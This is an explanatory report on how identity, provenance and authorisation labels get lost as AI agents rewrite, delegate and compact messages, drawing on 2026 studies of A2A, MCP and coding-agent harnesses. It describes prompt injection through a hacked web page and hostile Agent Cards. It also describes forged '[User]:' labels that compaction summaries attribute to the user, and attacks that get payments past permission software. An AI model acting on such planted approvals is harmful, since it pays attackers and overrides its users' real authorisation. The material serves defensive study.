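# Whether identity, provenance and authorisation labels survive as AI agents rewrite, delegate and translate messages

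## What are principal and provenance labels, and where are they stored?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then acts on other systems, for example by reading files, querying databases, sending messages or making payments. Agents increasingly pass work to one another, and the agent that carries out an action may never have dealt with the person who wanted it. Agents therefore need to pass along a record of who asked for the work, where its content came from, and what that person permitted. A label is any metadata that records one of these. It can be as informal as the word "(UNVERIFIED)" in a summary or as strict as a cryptographically signed file.

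The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the common standard by which agents call tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers functions to run, data to read and prompt templates to reuse, and the agent's software calls these through structured requests. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced its specification of 28 July 2026. That revision removed sessions, so each request is now independent and includes its own description of the calling software. Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists it as one of three founding contributions to the new foundation.

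The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is the common standard agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a message that opens a task, and eventually receives a result. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) stresses that the caller sees nothing of the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June; version 1.0 came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, the protocol moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

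In an example that uses both A2A and MCP, Ana asks her company's assistant to pay one approved invoice, for up to 500 euros, within an hour. The assistant delegates the invoice check to another company's agent over A2A. That agent reads the supplier's web page to confirm the bank details, calls a payment tool over MCP, and saves a note about the supplier in a memory that other agents also read. A2A's 2025 documentation describes the same split, with agents using A2A to talk to each other and MCP to use their own tools.

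### Who asked, where it came from, what is allowed

An identity label records who made a request. It must distinguish the principal, on whose authority the work happens, from the actor, the agent or program making the current request. When the call reaches the payment tool, the principal is still Ana and the actor is the checking agent, which has never dealt with her. Many organisations have no label that can make this distinction. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 21.9% for organisations that treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that several programs use, so the recipient cannot tell from the key which program is calling.

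A provenance label records where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. The errand involves at least two sources: the invoice, which somebody at Ana's company approved, and the web page, which the supplier, or anyone who has broken into the supplier's site, can change at any moment. The label matters when the two give different account numbers, because the outcome then depends on whether the component that releases the money can identify the source of each number.

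An authorisation label records what is allowed. In this case, it allows one payment of at most 500 euros, for that invoice, before the hour is up. The label describes only this task, whatever general powers the people and programs involved have. Ana may have the right to approve far larger sums, and the checking agent may make hundreds of payments a day for other customers.

One of these labels cannot substitute for another. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates identity from permission: authentication identifies the caller, but the service must still decide whether this agent may do this particular thing for this person now. Proof that a request came from Ana therefore does not establish whether she asked for 500 euros or 5,000.

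A recipient learns equally little about content from an identity label. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity, the credential a running program uses to prove which program it is, "authenticates the container and not the content". The checking agent can prove which process is calling and still send an account number that it read on a hacked page. A transfer of 480 euros to a thief's account could also satisfy the authorisation label, because it is one payment with the right invoice number in the reference line, under the limit and within the hour. Good provenance doesn't establish permission either, since a record that traces the account number back to the approved invoice does not show that Ana wants the invoice paid today.

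### The confused deputy

Security researchers have long known of a related failure, in which a program uses its valid authority for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write anywhere in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The billing records were also in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

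Every component had worked as designed. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse files in other directories, because users have good reasons to name them. It cannot refuse SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access to it, and a list of forbidden names would need a new entry for every new sensitive file. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who had invoked it and its own permission over SYSX, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the system had other kinds of authority besides file access.

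Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and permits its use. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and knowing the billing file's name would not be enough to write to it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the property that untrusted data does not influence trusted actions. On that reading, the problem concerns provenance as much as permission.

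The checking agent is in the same position as the compiler. It is acting for Ana here, it may also have standing permission to use the payment tool, and it gets the account number from a web page. If the tool checks only whether the agent may make payments, whoever wrote the page can use a permission that nobody gave them. A capability for this one invoice, with the payee and the limit fixed inside it, would stop the theft only if Ana's company had settled the payee before the agent read the page.

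### Three places to store a label

A sample A2A request that Ghumare prints in the second part of the guide contains all the places where a label can be stored. The request, for a driving route without tolls, is plain text. Next to it, a field named "role" holds the value ROLE_USER. Outside the message body, a transport header holds a token, which the receiving service checks before it grants access.

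**In the text.** An in-band label sits in the same text as the content it describes. For example, the assistant might open its message to the checking agent with "Ana has approved this invoice". These labels are convenient because any language model can read them and any protocol that carries text can carry them. They may also be the only option when a protocol has no better place for a label. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found that most handle transport and message format well but rely on prompts and custom wrappers to establish what messages mean.

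But anyone who can write text into the conversation can also write the label. The supplier's web page can contain the sentence "Ana has approved this invoice" too, and every agent that rewrites the message can reword or omit that sentence.

Message text is an even worse place for secrets. A2A has a task state, AUTH_REQUIRED, for an agent that lacks a credential or a human approval. Ghumare explains that the credential should arrive over a separate channel, because every agent in the chain can read the messages. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) claims that neither A2A nor MCP specifies what happens when an agent needs authority it does not have. That is somewhat harsh on A2A, given AUTH_REQUIRED, but the state is only a signal. Entering it authorises nothing, and a credential obtained during one interruption does not automatically cover later messages on the same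 task.

A label can be stored in a typed field, a separate slot in the message's data structure that the message's content cannot alter. For example, text from a web page cannot change the role field set by the sending program. But the sending program can set that field to any value, and so can every program that builds the next message in the chain, so the recipient relies on all of them to set it correctly.

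The fields in use today also carry less information than their names suggest. A2A's 2025 specification allows two roles, "user" and "agent", for the two sides of an exchange. The client program in Ghumare's guide sets the role to "user" in its code, so the assistant's message to the checking agent would be labelled "user" even though Ana never wrote it. In the sample request that the MCP project published in July 2026, the client information field contains "my-app" and a version number, which identify a piece of software but not a person.

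Labels can be stored in a signed token or a transport header. A signature lets the recipient detect any change to the data it covers. An agent that relays a signed token can copy, withhold or misuse it, but only the issuer can raise the limit from 500 to 5,000 euros. Ghumare notes that a valid signature on an Agent Card shows that nobody has altered the card, but the caller must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work.

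An unsigned header is protected only by the encrypted connection it travels over. That connection ends at the next machine, whose software writes new headers for the onward call. A2A handles identity at the level of the connection and its headers. Its 2025 documentation rules out putting user or client identity in the message body, and Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *A2ABREAK* that under version 1.0.0 agents authenticate each other one hop at a time and the protocol does not pass identity on. MCP's authorisation framework is likewise defined for HTTP-based transports, according to the Model Context Protocol specification. In the errand, the checking agent would receive the assistant's identity, and the payment tool would receive the checking agent's. Neither would receive Ana's name in a form it could verify unless somebody builds a way to forward it. Trent (2026) reaches the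 same conclusion in a practitioner's commentary, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, which says that the protocols provide a common message format but leave forwarding the user's identity to whoever sets up the gateway between agents and tools.

### A relay that rewrites

Mail servers and network routers copy the content they forward, so a label inside that content arrives with it. A language model takes in its instructions, along with any invoices, web pages and stored notes, as a single stream of text, then writes new text that may omit the label. The stream may contain headings and delimiters, but they don't guarantee that the model will keep instructions separate from data.

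Ghumare cites work by the security company Palo Alto Networks on Agent Cards whose descriptions and example prompts carry hostile instructions into the prompt of the agent that reads them. Honest input can be nearly as hard to sort. South gives the example of a user who uploads a scanned invoice with a voice command. The agent has to infer what the user wants and how far the permission extends, without the clear signal of a button click.

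The output has no built-in link to the input either. Suppose the assistant condenses Ana's request and the invoice into one paragraph for the checking agent. A signature over the original invoice does not cover that paragraph, and the model may or may not repeat a remark such as "(UNVERIFIED)" in it. How often models keep such remarks has to be measured.

Typed fields and tokens can avoid being rewritten if the harness carries them around the model. The harness is the ordinary program code that builds the model's input and carries out its tool calls, and it can copy a token exactly. Developers sometimes want the model to carry a value instead. Now that MCP has no sessions, its maintainers advise a server that must remember something between calls to issue a handle, a short reference that the model passes back as an argument. They see the handle's visibility to the model as an advantage. This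 advice is sensible for application state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, which is what it was written for. But a developer who stored Ana's permission in the same way would be sending it through the model, which generates its output afresh and might alter it.

Hardy's compiler was a simpler case. Each line of its code that wrote a file had a fixed purpose, so a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each one. The checking agent instead chooses a payee while it runs, based on text that already contains both Ana's wishes and the supplier's page.

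### When a label survives

As a working definition, a label survives a step if it reaches the next component and that component can read it, tell which content it applies to, check it, and act on it.

Any of these conditions can fail on its own. If the checking agent's harness drops Ana's name before it calls the payment tool, the tool never receives her name. If the note in shared memory lists two account numbers and ends with "unverified", a later agent can read the warning but cannot tell which number it applies to. The sentence "Ana has approved this invoice" is readable and clearly refers to this invoice, but the payment tool cannot verify it. A genuine signed limit of 500 euros has no effect if the tool checks only for a general permission to pay.

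Because of the fourth condition, whether a label survives depends on the recipient as well as the label, so the same token can survive a call to one payment tool and fail at another. Exact copying is neither necessary nor sufficient. A bridge is software that receives a request in one protocol and issues it in another. It may write Ana's limit in a new format, and the label survives if the payment tool can still verify and enforce it. If a chain of five agents repeats "approved by Ana" word for word but none of them had a way to check it, the label has failed at every step.

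## Do labels survive when a model summarises or rewrites a message?

Suppose the checking agent finds a new account number on the supplier's web page and reports it to Ana's assistant with "(UNVERIFIED)" beside it. The assistant condenses the report into two lines for the agent that keeps the supplier records. If the summary leaves out the label, the number looks as reliable as the amount on the approved invoice, although nobody has checked it. This is an example of laundering, in which rewriting or relaying content makes it appear to have more authority than its source had. Laundering can happen without an attacker, because a model can leave out that one word when it summarises the report.

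### Two meanings of semantic laundering

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give a formal definition. They use "taint" for a label that restricts how information may be used. Let T(t) be the set of taints on a text t, and let φ be a rewriting by a language model, such as a summary, a paraphrase or a translation. Semantic laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

The rewritten text has lost at least one of the original's labels and gained no new ones.

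Their example concerns a secret project, Titan, which a non-disclosure agreement covers. The research department's agent logs a repair, and two models in turn rewrite the entry:

1. t₀: "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication"
2. t₁: "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project"
3. t₂: "Improved login security"

The log entry starts with one label, so T(t₀) = {NDA: Titan}. Suppose the company's software assigns labels by searching for the word "Titan". The search finds nothing in t₂, and it finds nothing in t₁ unless somebody has also listed "flagship project". T(t₂) is then the empty set, a strict subset of {NDA: Titan}. A marketing agent could now put the sentence in a customer email with no sign that it describes work under the agreement.

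The label disappears here only because the software searches the wording for it. Wu and Gong conclude that restrictions should follow provenance. A program that records which sources went into a text can give the output every label those sources had, however the model words it. Their proof that no restriction gets lost this way depends on that record being complete. The method also restricts more than it needs to, since "Improved login security" would stay restricted even if it revealed no restricted information.

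The definition suits restrictive labels, such as "unverified" or a confidentiality notice, better than it suits permissions. If a summary drops Ana's approval, the message loses authority, and the worst result is probably a delay while somebody asks her again. But combining the labels from all the sources would be dangerous for permissions, because a summary of two invoices, only one of which Ana approved, would be labelled "approved by Ana" as if she had approved both.

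Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) had used the same term with another meaning a few months earlier, in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They call the chain of observations and valid inferences that supports a claim its warrant. They define laundering as what happens when a claim with a weak warrant crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and is then treated as having a strong one, although no step in between added an observation or a validated rule. Their standard case is an "expert" tool that is another language model. The agent calls it to assess a risk, it returns "High risk", and the harness stores that output in the same slot as a database query result.

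For Wu and Gong, laundering means removing a label. Romanchuk and Bondar use the word for giving a message an unwarranted status, which can happen without any change in its wording. If the checking agent asked an "account verification" tool, and that tool were a model that had read the same hacked page, the reply "account confirmed" would be recorded as a tool result. A harness could therefore preserve every restriction and still launder messages in this second sense.

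The proposed remedy is to sort tools by what they do. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators produce new claims, which the system should never record as observations. This would catch the false verification tool, but not a false account number on the supplier's page, because a program that fetches the page does observe its contents, whether or not they are true.

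Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that better models cannot remove the problem. This conclusion follows from their assumptions, one of which is that the harness treats all tool results alike. They offer no measurements, and their argument does not establish how often ordinary rewriting removes a label, which would have to be measured.

### What happened to an "unverified" tag

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied messages in which one agent claims that an action is authorised and a tag marks the claim as unverified. A typical message read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". Hu passed these messages through summarisers, which rewrote them as handoff notes for another agent, and through memory compressors, which shortened them into notes for storage. For the memory compressors, the audit covered only this one shortening, not later retrieval or sharing.

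The audit covered 60 summaries (12 from each of five models) and 250 memory notes (50 from each of five models). Two annotators sorted them without knowing which model had written each one. A note was "preserved" if a reader would clearly see that the authorisation was unconfirmed, "weakened" if only an attribution or a mild request to check remained, and "lost" if it presented the authorisation as fact. A fourth category was for notes that left out the authorisation claim entirely.

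Summarisers lost the status entirely in 10 to 13% of their outputs, and lost or weakened it in 17%. The average doesn't describe any of the five models well, because nearly all of the complete losses came from the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It lost the status in 5 to 7 of its 12 summaries, while the other four models together lost it once in 48.

Memory compression did far more damage:

| Memory compressor | Exact tag missing | Status lost | Status lost or weakened |
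|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | 44% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 66% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the worst result as a compressor, but it did not lose the status in any of its 12 summaries. The same model can evidently keep a label in one task and drop it in another, so a good result on summaries is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it writes notes for memory. However, the two tests used different scenarios, so the difference in task may not explain the whole gap.

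Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, annotated the summaries and memory notes. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.79 for summaries and 0.87 for memory notes), but there were no human annotations to compare theirs against. Weaker judges gave very different results. GPT-4o-mini, which was not given a "weakened" category, classified 75% of the same summaries as laundered.

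### Missing tags and loose caveats

The first column of the table gives the share of notes in which a search did not find the exact text of the tag. Every figure in it is higher than the corresponding share of notes that lost the status, because a model can delete "(UNVERIFIED)" and write that the planner "asserts it, but this has not been verified". The search counts that as a loss, although the reader still learns that the claim is unverified. For Mistral-7B, 60% of notes lacked the tag but only 36% lost its meaning. The share of missing tags is therefore an upper limit on outright loss.

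A word search can also miss damage to a label. Some summaries in Hu's tests stated the authorisation as the main point and moved the caveat to the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." In the errand, the equivalent would be "Pay 480 euros to the new account, as Ana approved. Verification not available." The caveat could refer to the account, the approval or the invoice, so the label has not survived under the working definition.

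Safety monitors are models that read such notes and then approve or refuse an action. They were far more likely to approve risky actions when the notes no longer marked information as unverified. A caveat at the end of the note only partly reversed this effect.

Hu also tested whether a more formal notation would protect the status. Hu gave a summariser the same content in three formats: ordinary prose, a status field in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and bracketed tags. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the status in all 40 prose messages but in only 10% of the JSON ones. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 20 to 25% of the prose messages and 85 to 88% of the JSON ones. No format was safe with both models, and JSON that passes through a model is still an in-band label.

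An instruction to summarise faithfully and keep provenance worked better. Judged by the monitors' later decisions, it removed the problem for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but only reduced it for the Qwen models.

### Measurements on newer models

The summarisers and compressors in Hu's audit were all small or older open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so their loss rates are poor estimates for the models that a company would choose for payments in late 2026. Wu and Gong tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and report policy violation rates of 14 to 98%. But they tested whether agents broke rules that depended on facts held in other departments, and such a violation does not show that rewriting removed a label.

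The closest study on 2026 frontier models appears to be *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures changes in certainty. The researchers asked models to rewrite single sentences and counted a rewrite as distorted if it stated the claim with more or less certainty than the original. One source sentence was a radiology remark that lung disease might explain a finding, and a small model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease outright. The study overlaps with provenance because the words that signal doubt include attributions such as "according to", but it does not measure whether a reader could still identify the source.

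Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases when rewriting a scientific finding as news, GPT-5.4 in 46.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5%. Claude and Gemini raised it more often than they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. News writing encourages a confident style, so the medical paraphrases are probably a better guide to how agents relay messages to one another. In those, the three models changed the certainty in 27.4%, 19.0% and 18.6% of cases respectively, mostly upwards.

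Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same developer. Within the Claude family, distortion in news rewriting fell from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Opus 4.7, but it barely changed in medical paraphrasing. Belem and colleagues reduced distortion in paraphrases of scientific text from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over five mostly smaller models, by asking the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the certainty unchanged. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, but about four in ten rewrites were still distorted.

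These figures also need caution. GPT-5.4-mini made the comparisons, and although it tracked the average human judgement better than a typical individual rater did, the raters agreed only weakly with one another. A bracketed "(UNVERIFIED)" is also harder to overlook than a mid-sentence "may". The results are a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem, but they do not measure how often explicit tags are lost.

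### Claims with separate status and source fields

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tracked claims through a chain of five agents. They used only claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next but received no new evidence. In the text-only version, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the structured version, each agent received a record containing the claim, its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these as JSON.

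Text-only claims often changed meaning. When the same model handled all five stages, 62.7% of final outputs kept the original meaning, averaged over five small open models. When five different models handled the stages in a fixed order, 31.3% did. The structured version raised these figures to 96.9% and 95.7%. It also cut the share of unsupported added detail in the mixed-model chain from 59% to 3%.

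This is strong evidence that the structured version keeps claims stable, at least with small models, but weaker evidence about labels. The text-only messages never contained a statement that the claim was unsupported, so the study does not compare a label in prose with the same label in a field. The two versions also differed in format, and a model that has to fill in a claim field may simply copy the claim. Cao and Dou leave measuring each component's contribution to future work.

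An output passed the field check only if it was valid JSON and its status, source, evidence and history all matched what the agent had received. Pass rates in the single-model chains ranged from 84.3% to 93.6% per stage. In the mixed chain, nearly all outputs passed at the first three stages, 64.6% passed at stage four (Mistral), and 99.9% passed at stage five (Granite).

Cao and Dou scored each agent against the record it received at that stage, so an agent that exactly copied a damaged record would pass. The recovery at stage five therefore does not mean that lost fields came back. The status, source and evidence stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the harness could have carried them without passing them through the models.

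### How losses compound over several hops

A message often goes through more than one rewriting. If the label survives the first step with probability p₁, the second with p₂ and so on, and if the steps are independent, the chance that it survives all n of them is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The following figures are calculated from that assumption, not measured. They count an output as keeping its label unless Hu's annotators called it "lost", which is generous because it includes weakened notes.

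- **Five summaries in a row.** With a loss of 10% at each step, 0.90⁵ = 0.59, so the label survives in 59% of cases. With a loss of 13%, 0.87⁵ = 0.50.
- **A summary, a memory note and another summary.** This could be the route of the warning about the supplier's account number. With the lowest loss rates, 0.90 × 0.64 × 0.90 = 0.52. With the highest, 0.87 × 0.10 × 0.87 = 0.08.
- **Five structured records.** Multiplying Cao and Dou's pass rates for the mixed chain gives 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.997 × 0.646 × 0.999 = 0.64. For the single-model chains the product is 0.60, although no single stage fell below 84%.

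Most of the loss in the second route happens at the memory step. Making the two summarisers perfect would raise the lower estimate only from 8% to 10%.

In practice, successive rewrites are unlikely to be independent. If one model keeps a phrase, the next will often keep it too, especially if both are copies of the same model. In Belem and colleagues' medical sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase. If the steps were independent and no later step corrected the change, that would rise to 67% after five (1 − 0.80⁵ = 0.67), but the observed figure was 40%. For scientific sentences, paraphrases after the first added little further change.

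Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains. They had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a 195-word news article 100 times in succession, instructing it to share the important parts, and repeated the chain 100 times. About two thirds of the 26 details they tracked disappeared in the first 20 steps, and the number remaining then settled at around nine.

That levelling off is little reassurance about labels, because only some kinds of detail survived. The name of the city survived every time, and the sum of money usually did. Hedges had a half-life of about one step, and quotations lasted only slightly longer. The article contained only two hedges and one sum of money, so the exact rates may not apply to other texts. If a chain of agents treated the errand in the same way, the final message would still mention the 480 euros but omit the doubt about the account.

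A later model could not restore the missing details either. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for a final version for a human reader, the average number of details rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. People who read texts from the end of such chains rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but recalled fewer of the facts. A human check at the last step may therefore come too late if the person sees only the summary.

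In a second experiment by the same authors, ten versions of one text, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, all moved towards a moderate tone when relayed. Rewriting therefore does not always add confidence, but labels still lose information because a warning and a confirmation end up sounding much the same.

The order of compression may matter as much as the number of steps. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents play small games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For all six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, the chain learned less than a single agent that kept its full history. In the games where this loss was largest, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of it when the writer of each note could read the complete record of earlier games. Telling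 the writer to keep a structured ledger changed little.

The agents in Liu's study had to work out rules for themselves, whereas labels are given to them. Consulting the record should help at least as much with labels, since the original "(UNVERIFIED)" is still there to copy. Ana's assistant can consult its own conversation, but the checking agent cannot, because A2A does not give it access to the assistant's memory. The checking agent and each later agent in the chain would need the original messages alongside the summary.

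## Do speaker labels survive when an agent condenses its own conversation?

A single agent keeps its original messages only until the conversation outgrows the model's input limit. The harness then replaces most of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes summarisation as the current default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hu's tests showed that an honest summary can drop the words that express doubt. Compaction can also destroy the record of who said what, sometimes before the summarising model reads any of the conversation.

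### How compaction works

A harness stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a typed field for its role. The usual roles are "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for whoever gives the agent its task, "assistant" for the model's output and "tool" for whatever a tool returns. In the checking agent's conversation, the request from Ana's assistant is a user message and the text of the supplier's page is a tool message.

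Compaction usually takes four steps:

1. The harness monitors the length of the conversation. Claude Code starts compaction about 13,000 word fragments short of the model's limit, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents.
2. The harness combines the history with a fixed set of instructions and sends both to a model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this procedure in Codex and finds that most popular agents do the same.
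3. The model writes a summary.
4. The harness puts the summary in place of the old messages, and the agent carries on from there.

Speaker labels are at risk in step 2, when the harness prepares the history for the summariser, and in step 4, when it has to give the summary a role.

In step 2, some harnesses flatten the history into one string, turning each message's role from a typed field into an in-band text label such as "[User]:" or "[Tool result]:". The vulnerable harnesses also fail to escape labels that appear inside a message, so a reader cannot tell them from the harness's own. If the supplier's page contains a line that starts with "[User]:", the string will have two such lines, one from the request and one from the page. A summariser that accurately follows the labels will list both as the user's instructions.

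### Nine harnesses compared

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how often summaries in nine coding-agent harnesses attribute a forged approval to the user. Each test conversation contained a tool result with a forged statement that the user had approved an action. Dabirsiaghi ran each harness's own compaction prompt and serialiser (the code that prepares the conversation for the summariser) on three frontier models, five times per model. Another model then judged whether the summary recorded the approval as the user's.

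In the five harnesses that flatten the conversation, summaries attributed the forged approval to the user in all 15 trials for pi, opencode and Aider, 14 of 15 for OpenHands and 13 of 15 for Cline. This never happened in the four harnesses that keep roles typed (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue). When the conversations contained no forged statement, no summary from any harness reported an approval.

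The typed harnesses achieved this even though the forged statement often reached the summaries of Codex and Continue. Those summaries attributed it to a document, and some summaries from typed harnesses flagged it as a possible attack. Keeping the statement with its source is right for an agent that needs to remember what it has read. The checking agent should remember that the supplier's page gives a new account number, as long as its summary records that the number came from the page.

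A separate experiment isolated the effect of the forged label. With pi's prompt, summaries attributed the statement to the user in 87% of trials when it had a forged "[User]:" in front of it, and in 6% when the same words had no label. The length of the conversation made no difference. pi's summaries misattributed the statement in all three trials at each of seven lengths, up to about 908,000 tokens. Further compactions did not correct the error either, and pi's rate stayed at 67% through all five rounds.

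These rates come from synthetic conversations. Dabirsiaghi, who works at the security company Pixee, used real prompts and serialisers but mostly did not run the complete products. The judge was a model, although a model from another family agreed with it on all 18 summaries in a cross-check. With only 15 trials per harness, the observed rate of zero is also imprecise. If the trials were independent, zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 18% for a single typed harness, or about 5% for the four together.

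The harnesses also differ in their prompts and summary formats, so typed roles may not explain the whole gap. Codex's score is the least informative. Codex writes summaries in plain prose with no section for the user's instructions, so an earlier scoring method recorded 0% even when Dabirsiaghi gave its prompt a flattened conversation, which the real product does not do. Gemini CLI offers a better comparison. Its prompt produced false attributions in 46 to 62% of trials on flattened conversations, depending on the model, and in none of 15 trials on the typed messages the product uses. The two experiments were not identical, but such a large difference with the same prompt is good evidence that flattening is the main cause.

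Agents that resumed from such a summary took actions that no user had approved, both in sandboxed tests and in three of six runs of the complete pi program.

### The summary returns as a user message

A harness can keep every role typed in step 2 and still mislabel the result in step 4. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the harness inserted the summary into the conversation as a user message. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, does the same. Three of the four harnesses that scored 0% in Dabirsiaghi's test therefore present the whole summary as the user's words, even if a sentence in it attributes a statement to a web page.

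A model can still read that sentence, but a program that relies on the role field will miss the distinction. Fei and colleagues tested Progent, a program that works out what an agent may do from the user's request and blocks everything else. In one test, the user first gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policies that Progent derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, compared with 0% when it derived them from the user's own words.

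Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, but the researchers had it write a new one for each request. Later summaries could not affect a policy fixed at the start, but such a policy would block much legitimate work. In a separate test, agents completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions under a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 under a new one.

Warnings in the summary helped only against some attacks. Two frontier summarisers flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. They rarely flagged an account number that the attacker had presented as ordinary data, because it looked like any other account number. Fei and colleagues prove a general limit for software that decides from text alone:

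p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the probability that the software accepts a value, such as an account number, when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and p_A is the same probability when an attacker wrote the record. P_L and P_A are the distributions of all the text the software reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between these distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The software's decision depends only on the text, so it can treat the two cases differently only as far as the text differs. If a false notice looks exactly like a genuine one, the software will accept both equally often, however good the summariser is.

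### Repairs in code and in the prompt

The smallest fix for a harness that flattens messages is to escape role labels inside tool results before joining the messages. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce false attribution to the rate for unlabelled text, which was 6% with pi's prompt. This assumes that a model treats text with an escaped label like unlabelled text. The rate for unlabelled text was 28% with Gemini CLI's prompt when its rule against injected instructions was removed. Keeping the messages typed is a stronger fix because there is then no label for text in a page to imitate, and four released harnesses already do this.

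A harness can also check the finished summary by comparing each statement attributed to the user with the real user messages, which it still has in memory. Requiring an exact match rejected 72 to 100% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. Dabirsiaghi's working version instead marks a statement as unattributed if it resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user said. At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of false attributions and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate statements. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly marked 9%.

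The 2% comes from 324 statements in only four sessions, and nobody has yet tried to defeat the check. An attacker who imitated the user's wording would probably get past it more often.

Instructions to the summariser did much less. Dabirsiaghi tested Gemini CLI's rule against injected instructions by running its prompt on flattened conversations with and without the rule:

| Developer of the summarising model | False attribution without the rule | With the rule | Share stopped |
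|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 53% | 46% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 62% | 25% |
| Zhipu | 86% | 60% | 30% |

Dabirsiaghi's headline range of 13 to 25% excludes the Zhipu model, on which the rule worked best. Even on that model, most of the false attributions remained. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the history does not identify who wrote them, and the model still has to list what the user asked for.

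None of these measures changes the role of the summary. OpenAI has addressed that problem in Guardian, the Codex component that reviews actions before they run. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues altered stored summaries to include a claim that the user had a pending request. The earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 unauthorised payments on that basis, and the new version approved none.

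Fei and colleagues go further and give the agent and the permission software different inputs. The harness authenticates each user message when it arrives and stores it word for word. After compaction, the agent reads the summary, but the permission software reads only the stored user messages. If any of these messages is missing, altered or out of order, the software permits nothing. In 40 simulated attacks, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading a summary. The design is a prototype, tested on replayed sessions. According to *Harness Engineering*, Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, already puts earlier user messages back beside the summary, though it does this to preserve the user's goals.

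### Do models respect typed roles?

Dabirsiaghi argues that the root cause is a bug in harness code, and that earlier work wrongly blamed models for failing to track where text came from. This is largely right for flattened conversations, because once two lines carry the same label, a model can only infer from context which one the harness wrote. But results also varied by model, as the table shows, and keeping roles typed helps only if models use the labels.

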